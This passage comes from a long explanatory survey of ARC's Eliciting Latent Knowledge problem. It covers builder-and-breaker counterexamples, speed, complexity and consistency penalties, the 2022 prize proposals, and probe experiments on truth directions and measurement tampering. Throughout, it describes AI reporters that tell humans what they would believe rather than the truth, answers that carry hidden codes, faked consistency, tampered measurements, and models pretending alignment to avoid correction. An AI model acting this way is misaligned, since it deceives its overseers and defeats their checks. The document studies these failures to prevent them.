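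The claim that gradient descent is more efficient than science is also unproved. Christiano and colleagues would accept it as a valid move for the builder to show that groups of humans can learn anything gradient descent can. Until the builder shows this, the breaker needs only a possible gap in efficiency. The claim that the gap exists in practice is an empirical bet. Researchers could begin to test it by training models to predict something and then measuring how many more resources it takes to get explanations that people understand.

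### Simple models instead of real networks

Failure on a Bayes net is a reason to reject a strategy for real networks only if their messiness wouldn't make the strategy work. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A big, messy model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a few neurons that are easy to understand, but less likely to have it in every part.

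The messiness of real networks could still delay a method's failure until the networks are larger. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters. It might work for real networks with up to a trillion, because most of a real network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. This doesn't matter for worst-case research, but it would matter a great deal to a developer with a network of 100 billion parameters.

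Surviving the Bayes net is much weaker evidence that a strategy works. Christiano thinks a scheme is more likely to work for simple models and fail for complicated ones than the reverse, so if a scheme survived the simple ones, he would move on to the complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues also tried other simple cases, including a predictor that makes logical deductions, and ran into the same difficulties. They expect that moving to messier systems will eventually require experiments.

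Christiano and colleagues also don't count some silly failures against the builder. For example, a reporter could answer every question correctly until 2022 and then output "banana", and labels collected before 2022 would not reveal the problem. The researchers avoid such counterexamples because they think realistic regularization would deal with them. This is a bet about training, though a modest one, since machine learning would be of little use if networks often generalized this way.

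Learned optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run a search or a learning process, are a more serious omission. For example, while predicting the video, a predictor might train a small model to simulate the objects in the vault faster. The small model could contain information that the rest of the predictor doesn't represent. An honest reporter would have to solve ELK again for this small model. But the easiest way for a reporter to do well in training might be to train an inner reporter that outputs what a human would believe, which brings back the human simulator one level down.

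Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas for handling learned optimizers. Humans could be given the inner model and apply ELK to it themselves, the reporter could be required to supply evidence that its answer is good, or a solution to ordinary ELK might work unchanged on the inner model. They don't know whether the problem of unfamiliar concepts makes up 50% or only 5% of what remains to be solved. They are also fairly sceptical of research that assumes away one of the two problems to work on the other, because important difficulties may fall between them. They still start with unfamiliar concepts because they think any solution for learned optimizers will probably build on a solution for the simpler case.

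ARC told contest entrants not to worry about optimizers in the original predictor, but they did have to consider whether their own training method would encourage the model to become an optimizer.

### Whether narrow answers are enough

Restricting the breaker to plain questions about concrete things makes rejections stronger, since a reporter that can't be trusted about a diamond can't be trusted about anything subtler. It also makes the builder's problem smaller, and Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving this smaller problem would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People would only need to know that they were safe and that things were as they seemed. They could leave hard questions, such as which future is best, to their future selves instead of asking the AI.

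Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might guide an AI that is choosing between plans:

1. For each plan, the AI predicts what might happen to its owner over the next day. The owner asks narrow questions about these possible future selves, such as whether they have eaten and whether anybody has harmed them.
2. The owner chooses the future self they would most trust to make decisions.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
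4. It carries out the plan that the last person in the chain would like best.

This needs four further assumptions. The AI must be able to keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans to gain influence. People must be content with an AI that mostly waits for them to work out what is good. The AI must be capable of basic reasoning about what humans want. The people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

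Narrow questions can also miss manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips shows the owner a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the owner decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point, so no narrow question reveals the manipulation.

Christiano and colleagues would compare this owner with the people the owner would have become after watching other advertisements. Almost all of them would dislike the paperclip future, which is a reason not to trust the one who likes it. But this comparison could mislead if most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, because the sane people who breathed normal air would then be the exception. The AI would need to know which conditions humans are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which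 a solution to ELK may not make possible.

Christiano and colleagues find these ideas plausible enough that they don't reject a strategy merely because it can't detect subtle manipulation. Anyone who deployed a narrow solution would be betting that the ideas work.

### Adding an assumption when every algorithm looks doomed

The first two of the four assumptions amount to strategy-stealing, the assumption that people with aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's ways of gaining influence. If an unaligned AI would gain influence by building factories and reinvesting the profits, an aligned AI could do the same and hold the proceeds until its owners decided how to use them.

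This may be false. Keeping people alive and free to change their minds might slow the aligned AI down, or people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because they wrongly think it's a good idea.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds such an assumption only when he has run out of new algorithms and reexamined the failure stories in more detail. If he assumed strategy-stealing, for instance, he could rule out a story in which an AI answers every question honestly but its owners lose everything to a competitor whose strategy they could not copy.

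Ruling out a story by assumption is a bet, because the algorithm fails if that story is true. An assumption isn't more likely to be true just because alignment looks impossible without it. A researcher who chooses an assumption after seeing which stories defeat his algorithms may also be tempted to pick whatever saves them.

However, the rule makes the bet visible. Anyone who doubts strategy-stealing can put the discarded stories back and see which algorithms fail. Christiano thinks it is valuable, when relying on such an assumption, to state it concretely and explain why it means the failure can be set aside. He would even count finding a general story about why alignment is impossible as a kind of victory, partly because it might reveal which empirical assumptions any working approach needs.

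The ELK report states its bets less openly than this rule suggests. Christiano and colleagues mention the link to strategy-stealing only in a footnote to an appendix, and the reporter that outputs "banana" only in a footnote. Readers who follow just the rounds of the game will miss both.

### The odds that a solution exists

The belief that some strategy works in the worst case doesn't help either the builder or the breaker. If it is false, every rejection of a proposed strategy still stands. The belief does support the decision to spend years on the game.

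Christiano's 25–50% estimate was the chance of *finding* a strategy that seems to work. In the ELK report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is *possible* to solve, and a 25% chance that major progress would change the picture within a year. His co-authors had different views.

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano says that his optimism comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Alignment had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. He finds that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand why they can't, and he knew of no good reason alignment should be impossible. Modern machine learning also relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so perhaps alignment can rely on such algorithms too. His main reason for doubt was that the problem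 is so imprecise, since nobody has said exactly what makes a story plausible or which facts about reality an algorithm may rely on.

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of ELK was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. By the end of 2021, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest cases. This gave them hope, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty.

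Christiano also relied on a feeling that egregious misalignment is a strange failure that people should be able to avoid if they know what they are doing. Commenters objected that one should expect it from optimizing for almost anything. Christiano changed his wording but kept the intuition, comparing misalignment to a malicious file that records everything its victim types. This may well happen without precautions, but good programmers should be able to prevent it however file compression works. Another commenter observed that most possible bridges would fall down, yet people who finish a bridge can bet that it will stand. The reply was that somebody knows how to design such a bridge, while nobody could yet do this for alignment, and the software comparison has the same weakness.

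Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one, even though they grant the builder shared concepts and perfect feedback. The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy does not favor any robustly capable agent over another.

The result lowers the odds only for strategies that judge a model by its answers. ARC already suspected that better data would not be enough and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

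## Whether the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator

A builder who can't tell the direct translator from the human simulator by their answers can still try to tell them apart by their structure. The builder might guess that the direct translator is simpler, since the predictor already represents where the diamond is and the direct translator only has to look this up, while the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues treat this guess as one of the builder's proposals rather than a premise of ARC's method, and they reject it because the direct translator can be the more complicated of the two.

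The guess enters the game through a regularizer, as in the calculation about wrong labels. For a reporter with parameters θ, training minimizes

*J*(θ) = *L*(θ) + λ*R*(θ),

where *L* is the loss on the training questions and λ*R* is the weighted penalty, with λ > 0. With perfect labels the two reporters have the same loss, so it cancels:

*J*(translator) − *J*(simulator) = λ(*R*(translator) − *R*(simulator)).

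Training selects the reporter with the lower penalty, however small λ is, if we grant the builder that training finds the reporter with the lowest *J*. The builder then needs a penalty that is lower for the translator than for the human simulator, whatever the predictor looks like. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties.

### Complexity, and where the order flips

The simulator has to represent every human concept and the relationships between them, because it repeats the human's reasoning. The translator only has to represent where each concept appears in the predictor. So the builder penalizes complexity to favor the translator, for example with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The builder can also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. A translator for that question needs very few concepts, but a simulator needs its whole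 model of the human to answer it well. Even one reliable narrow reporter would help, since the builder could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker answers by making the predictor bigger. A human simulator consists of the human's model, a way of doing inference in it and a way of reading the video off the predictor, and its size depends only on the human's model. The direct translator's size has no such limit, because it grows with each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the human's. There are many such layers if, for example, the predictor represents a room in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in it.

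Some invented numbers show how the order flips. Let the simulator take 1,000 units to describe, and let the translator take 150 units plus 300 for each layer:

| The predictor thinks in terms of | Layers | Translator | Simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and diamonds | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | Translator |
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 450 | 1,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 750 | 1,000 | Translator |
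| Atoms | 3 | 1,050 | 1,000 | Simulator |
| Fields | 4 | 1,350 | 1,000 | Simulator |

The translator and the simulator are equally long when 150 + 300*n* = 1,000, at about 2.8 layers. If the builder asks a single question and this makes the translator a tenth as long, the equation becomes 15 + 30*n* = 1,000, and the translator becomes longer than the simulator at about 33 layers. Narrow questions therefore only delay the problem. The exact shape of the growth doesn't matter, because a translator that grows without limit eventually becomes longer than a simulator of fixed length.

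Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that nobody could add layers forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

They also apply the argument to the Game of Life. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each object humans can name, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human's model contains only rules such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", and its length grows more slowly than the patterns do. If the objects are large enough, the translator is longer than the human's model.

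The simulator might be even simpler, because a predictor of the real world has to predict people and so probably contains a model of human reasoning that the reporter could reuse. If reuse cut the simulator's complexity from 1,000 units to 400, the order in the table would reverse at rigid bodies. Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on this. A builder might find a way to prevent the reuse, and a simulator that models humans from scratch could still be simpler than the translator.

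Anyone who uses a complexity penalty in practice is betting that training gives real networks concepts close enough to ours. The linear translation in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* is a strong version of this bet, because it rules out stacked layers of abstraction, which would make the translator longer.

### Computation time

The simulator has to do inference in the human's entire net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. This suggests penalizing the time a reporter takes.

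Size is a problem here too, because if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes and an answer depends on many of them, reading them all may take longer than simulating a human. But this assumes that the simulator's running time is fixed. ARC worries about a simulator that reasons as well as it can with human concepts, which could take more and more computation on hard questions. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow with the predictor.

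So the breaker must also claim that the inference problems in the training data are not too hard for the simulator. Some certainly are. For example, a human operator could encrypt a message and ask what it says. The operator knows the answer, so the label is right, and the simulator has no practical way to work it out. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so the translator also fails. The builder needs questions that are too hard for the simulator, that the predictor has solved, and whose answers humans know. Direct translation must also be a simpler way to save time than any other change to the simulator.

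Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the direct translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the idea for further research.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reply to this part of the report, is more sceptical. A speed prior is a preference for fast models, which is what a time penalty creates. If the preference is strong enough, its author argues, training finds neither reporter but a lookup table that has memorized the training answers and is useless on new questions. To avoid this, the builder has to penalize complexity as well. Write *t* for a reporter's running time, *c* for its complexity and λₜ and λ꜀ for the two weights. With equal loss, the translator now wins only if

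λₜ(*t*(simulator) − *t*(translator)) > λ꜀(*c*(translator) − *c*(simulator)).

In ARC's worst case, the breaker can make the right-hand side as large as it likes, so for any fixed saving in time there is a predictor for which the translator is too complicated. To answer this, the builder would have to show that the time saved grows at least as fast as the extra complexity. The reply reports finding many additional terms that help the translator, but none that worked without a complexity term beside it.

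A commenter objected that a lookup table isn't always the fastest option. If speed means the depth of a circuit, finding one entry among *n* takes about log *n* steps, while a function that depends only on the last digit of its input takes a fixed number. The reply was that realistic tasks need more depth than a lookup. Its author considers circuit size, the total number of logic gates, the best candidate for a speed penalty. Circuit size already includes a preference for short descriptions, so nobody has to choose how to weigh speed against description length. There is no clear reason why the resulting balance should favour the translator, though also no strong reason why it shouldn't.

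Speed penalties can also make a model generalize badly. Suppose a model is trained to predict spheres bouncing in a box, and the spheres mostly hit their near neighbours during training. A fast model checks only neighbouring pairs for collisions, so it misses collisions once the spheres start to mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem. Another problem arises if the reporter runs its own search for a way to answer. The fastest search tends to find the algorithm that is easiest to find, which is probably a simple one. A speed penalty on the reporter could then lead it to favour simple algorithms.

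*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restates the hope that reusing the predictor's net is always faster than mapping it onto the human's, but then argues that which reporter training favors depends on how much each lowers the loss per unit of computation, relative to the length of its description. The simulator could do better on that measure unless somebody adjusts the penalty very carefully. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defends combining the speed and simplicity penalties to prevent a different failure, in which a model pretends to be aligned so that gradient descent won't change its goals. One argument for the speed penalty is that a deceptive model spends extra time working out that it should pretend. This argument doesn't apply to the human simulator, which computes the wrong thing but has no hidden goal to reason about.

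### Reading the predictor early

The predicted video is the last variable the predictor computes. A reporter that depends on it is suspicious, because an honest answer about the diamond should depend on the variables that represent the diamond. The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalizes it for all the computation that went into producing them. The penalty also includes the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest itself.

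Suppose that in a ten-minute video, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and removes the diamond at minute 5, and the screen rips at minute 9. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" once the predictor has reached minute 5. The simulator's answer depends on whether a human will ever see a clue, so it has to wait for the rest of the video.

The breaker changes the order of events. At minute 1 the robber tampers with the camera so well that no human will ever notice, and he will take the diamond at minute 5 only if the theft can go undetected. At minute 1 nobody can tell whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that no human will believe it was. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the human will think so can therefore stop at minute 1, four minutes ahead of the translator. The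 humans are always right in training, so the shortcut never makes the reporter less accurate there. Looking for such arguments also takes computation, but if the predictor is so large that every further minute takes a great deal more, even a small chance of stopping early makes the search worthwhile.

### Fitting only one predictor

A direct translator is tailored to a particular predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor whose nodes mean something else. A human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video, so it would work with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter based on how many predictors it works well with, for example by the logarithm of that number.

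Nobody can count all these predictors, so their algorithm measures how easily one can find a simpler one. Let *p* be the parameters of a predictor, *p*₀ those of the actual one and *r* those of the reporter. Let *D*(*p*, *r*) measure how implausible the reporter's answers look to a human when it is attached to predictor *p*. Define

*F*(*p*) = *D*(*p*, *r*) + ‖*p*‖²,

where ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and stands for complexity. The penalty is

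*R*(*r*) = *F*(*p*₀) − min *F*(*p*) + ‖*r*‖²,

with the minimum taken over all predictors. If a much simpler predictor would suit the reporter just as well, the difference between the first two terms is large. If the reporter suits only the actual predictor, the difference is close to zero, and the reporter pays only for its own complexity. In effect, a good translator does double duty, because a description of how the predictor's concepts match human ones also says a lot about the predictor.

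*D* has to be defined carefully, because a predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting happening is very simple, and almost any reporter can describe its videos plausibly. Christiano and colleagues would also have to compare conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be in the room at minute 11 if it was there at minute 10.

The breaker builds a human simulator that has memorized the predictor. Before each answer it makes a random spot check, and if the predictor differs from what it has memorized, it outputs nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor and takes hardly any extra time. Its only real expense is the memorized description, so it beats the translator whenever

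*c*(simulator) + *c*(predictor) < *c*(translator).

In the invented units above, a simulator of 1,000 and a predictor of 300 total 1,300, less than the 1,350 for a translator from fields. This requires a predictor with an enormous net but a very short description. A model of physics is one example, since a huge number of atoms obey the same few laws.

This account leaves out that a predictor also needs to know how things are likely to start out, including what the people in the room are like, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because either reporter helps compress the part of the predictor that describes humans. But they don't consider the question completely settled.

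### Consistency across inputs

A human simulator gives answers that should convince a human considering one input at a time. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, it will report tampering only in that one. A human who compared the two answers might become suspicious, even though each looks fine by itself.

Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example of a subtler pattern. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and the vault has a 1% chance of doing so. Let X be a feature of the action sequence that looks innocent, such as repeated access to one location in memory, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present, while the human's model assigns it only 1%. The diamond looks safe on camera if the vault stops the robber or if the tampering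 works. So when X is present, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to a safe-looking video, while the human's model assigns about 2%.

The simulator takes the videos from the predictor and the explanations from the human. Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human's model finds tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly between them:

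| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both explanations, since either one makes the other unnecessary. A builder could look for this negative correlation and penalize it.

The hope is that keeping such a story consistent is harder than telling the truth. In a parallel case from complexity theory, a single witness can prepare the most convincing answer to each question as it comes, but two witnesses who can't communicate must give matching stories without knowing each other's questions. In general, they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. A reporter is in a similar position when the builder compares its answers across randomly chosen inputs.

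The breaker's new reporter plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for a correlation that a human check would flag, and shifts its answers to cancel it without changing the predicted video. To do this, it must determine in which direction the human's expectations are wrong. It could run the full predictor on many inputs, but that would take a lot of compute, and a model of intermediate size might be enough. Suppose the human's net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model use two millionths of the compute of a single predictor run.

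Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They only suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They also think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the direct translator a large computational advantage. That would help the builder, but the human's expectations contain mistakes, so an honest reporter will fail some of the checks and a dishonest one may look more consistent.

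### Relying on a weakly refuted penalty

Of the penalties they consider, Christiano and colleagues come closest to defending those on computation time and inconsistency. To use them on a real network, a developer would have to claim that the training questions require inference that takes a lot of computation in human concepts but that the network has already done. The developer would also have to claim that no intermediate model that takes little computation lets a dishonest reporter fake the right correlations.

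These are bets on training, but they include a difficult mathematical claim, that honesty is the *fastest* way to pass the checks. That claim covers every possible reporter, so an experiment that shows which reporter gradient descent found in a particular network can't rule out a faster dishonest one.

Christiano and colleagues would accept a weaker result, in which the best dishonest reporter has to use direct translation somewhere inside it. The reporter that stops at minute 1 does this when it looks for arguments that the diamond is really safe. Imitative generalization might then let humans learn the translator and the shortcut as separate pieces and discard the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to have this form.

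Another idea is to shorten the translator. The reporter could contain a few clues (diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and they occur in the earth's mantle) and search for the arrangement of quarks that fits everything else humans believe about diamonds, so it wouldn't have to spell out which arrangements are diamonds. In the invented units, this might shrink a description from 1,350 to 100. But a human simulator also fits what humans believe, so the clues would have to exclude it, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such clues exist.

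*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes that, if a powerful AI arrived tomorrow, we train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and distrust any plan if even one reporter mentions tampering. This is a much weaker bet than relying on any single penalty, because only one reporter has to be honest about each dangerous plan. The approach fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

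### What 197 proposals added

At the start of 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. A proposal could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample listed so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new. ARC combined the features of the earlier stories into one very hard case, in which the predictor's net is arbitrarily large but has a short description, the translation is arbitrarily complex, inference in the human's net takes little compute, and one can sometimes predict what a human will believe before knowing what is true. Anyone who proposed a regularizer was supposed to have a concrete example with all of these features in which the regularizer favoured the translator.

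*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, according to *ELK prize results*, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize that the rules allowed for. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

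The main families are below. Proposals in the first two received honourable mentions, and the others won prizes.

| Proposal | Story that defeats it | Must the simulator be cheaper in some way? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses the state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video | Yes |
| Penalize reporters that are useful for predicting human beliefs | A scrambled human simulator is useless for any other task | Yes |
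| Reward answers that help another AI | The answers contain a hidden code | No |
| Require similar answers for similar states of the predictor | Similar states can represent very different worlds | No |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | Fewer variables reveal the human's belief than the truth | Yes, in variables read |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The shortest code describes what a human would believe | Yes, in length of code |
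| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | A tiny signal tells the reporter which story to tell | Yes, in size of the change |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A new way of predicting needs a whole new translator | Yes |
| Let the predictor hand work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor invents a scene that makes the helper do useful calculations | No |

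The series of reporters depends most directly on simplicity. For a weak predictor, the translator may well be the simplest reporter. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating the translator should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest.

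The invented units show how this can fail. At first the predictor models the world in terms of people and diamonds. The translator takes 150 units and the simulator 1,000. Small updates take perhaps 20 units each, so the reporter stays honest. Then the predictor starts making some predictions in terms of fields. Translating these takes 1,350 units from the start, even though they may contribute very little at first, while simulating a human still takes 1,000. Adding a simulator for only the new predictions takes the fewest units. The resulting reporter is honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

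The continuity proposal penalizes a reporter whose answers change suddenly between similar situations. The breaker can defeat it without comparing how simple the two reporters are. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty seems to catch it. But the builder has to measure how similar two situations are, and the natural way is to compare the predictor's internal states. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state, even though the new sentence describes a very different world. The translator's answers then have to jump too, so it is also penalized.

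Rewarding answers that help another AI fails for a different reason. One version asks a second model to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, in the hope that honest answers are the most informative. A reporter could hide information in its choice of words, and proposals that allowed this got only an honourable mention. Better proposals restricted the possible answers and checked them for consistency. The breaker then had to suppose that the reporter could hide a code in its answers about facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Builders can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts uncertain. ARC gave the better proposals prizes because it regarded the breaker's supposition as a substantial extra assumption about the world.

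In some of the other stories, it is also less certain than the table suggests that little computation is needed. The shortest code for the predictor's state would leave out everything that means nothing to a human, so it would be shorter than any code that supports honest translation. But the most direct way to find it is to list every possible world. ARC had to assume that an approximation requiring little computation exists, and expected a real compressor to mix honest translation with human simulation.

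### Proposals since 2024

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues leaves open whether some penalty on structure reliably selects the honest reporter, since such a penalty favours some capable agents over others. But they extend their result to systems that aren't agents, such as the proposed "Scientist AI", so a builder can't avoid it just by training a model that only answers questions.

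*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes that developers train a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is in each case. In deployment, they ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. In support, the paper cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find directions in a network's internal activity that track the truth. These findings are evidence that models have the knowledge, which ELK already assumes. They don't establish whether asking for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward gets a model to report that knowledge.

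Several contestants in 2022 had suggested something similar, and ARC's reply to them applies here. Let *H*(*n*) be the judgment of the *n*th evaluator, with higher numbers for better ones, and suppose training covers *H*(1) to *H*(*N*). If the data doesn't show which evaluator produced each label, the model may learn to imitate some *H*(*M*) that is better than all of them but can still be fooled. Labelling the data with *n* prevents this, because the model has to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes. But the simplest way to do that may be to model how the developers produced the data. If such a model is asked about an *n* that they could never have produced, it might treat the number as most likely a mistake and answer accordingly.

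## What experiments show about the reporters that networks learn

Builders and breakers argue about which kind of reporter a training method could produce, but researchers can also train reporters and see which kind they get. To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, they need questions that a human would get wrong, that the network has the information to answer, and whose correct answers someone still knows. Experimenters usually meet these conditions by inventing a stand-in for the mistaken human, such as a fictional character, and keeping the correct answers to these questions out of the training data.

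Most of these experiments use a simple reporter called a probe. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

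### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels, so that human mistakes could not get into the training. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives them. Training minimizes the average of

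(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is zero if either probability is 0, and it stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to get the models to imitate the errors. Most did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

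But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out truth. For any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, setting *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero.

The proof does not establish which feature training will find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy dropped to 50% at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones, and many probes instead identified the random word perfectly.

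In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. When the prompts described only her general outlook, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on the texts where that outlook affected it. These probes share the human simulator's fault, because they report what somebody believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will also confuse a model's knowledge with a simulated character's.

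Using this method therefore means betting that training has made truth the most prominent feature in the activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method with a similar weakness. That method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun.

### From easy questions to hard ones

ARC's baseline uses labels, but only for questions that humans can answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained this way stay truthful on harder questions. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors if it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is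 one too high, so he agrees that 31 + 24 = 65.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For Alice, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to report either. The floor was 0.53, which a probe trained on Bob's answers scored on his hard questions. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

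This favours the builder, although the kind of reporter depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector from the probes' readings on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, but such a detector can only flag answers that may be wrong, not supply the right ones.

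Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a closer analogue of the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and fake all three results. A model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They have a trusted set of programs without tampering and an untrusted set whose true labels they do not use for training.

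One technique is to look for failed tampering, where the measurements disagree. If the vault still shines but its description no longer contains "Diamond", somebody has probably interfered. A probe that learns to recognize these cases may also recognize successful tampering, where all the measurements agree.

The model predicted individual measurements in the diamond dataset with an AUROC of 0.97. On that dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. The paper's accounts of how close they came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true labels, conflict. No technique beat the simplest baselines at telling correct programs from programs that merely pass their tests. In a dataset of stories about an AI that has to make a profit, some probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate faked profits as more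 genuine than real ones.

Later work asked how large a jump in difficulty a probe can survive. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used statements that require more and more steps to check. Their simplest task has statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones claim that exactly two cities on a list are in a given country, with two cities on the list in one task and five in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters:

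| Training task | Test task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two cities | Five cities | 0.57 |
| Five cities | Five cities | 0.82 |
| Two arithmetic operations | Three arithmetic operations | Below 0.65 |

The second row shows that the activations contained much of the information that the two-city probe missed. Probes transferred well between simple factual tasks, even from single facts to pairs of facts.

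These failures don't show that the probes had become human simulators, since no mistaken human appears in the data. A probe can also fail because it has learned something that matches the truth only on easy questions. For instance, a model can check a claim about two cities by looking up two facts, without counting. ARC's choice between two reporters leaves out this more ordinary kind of error.

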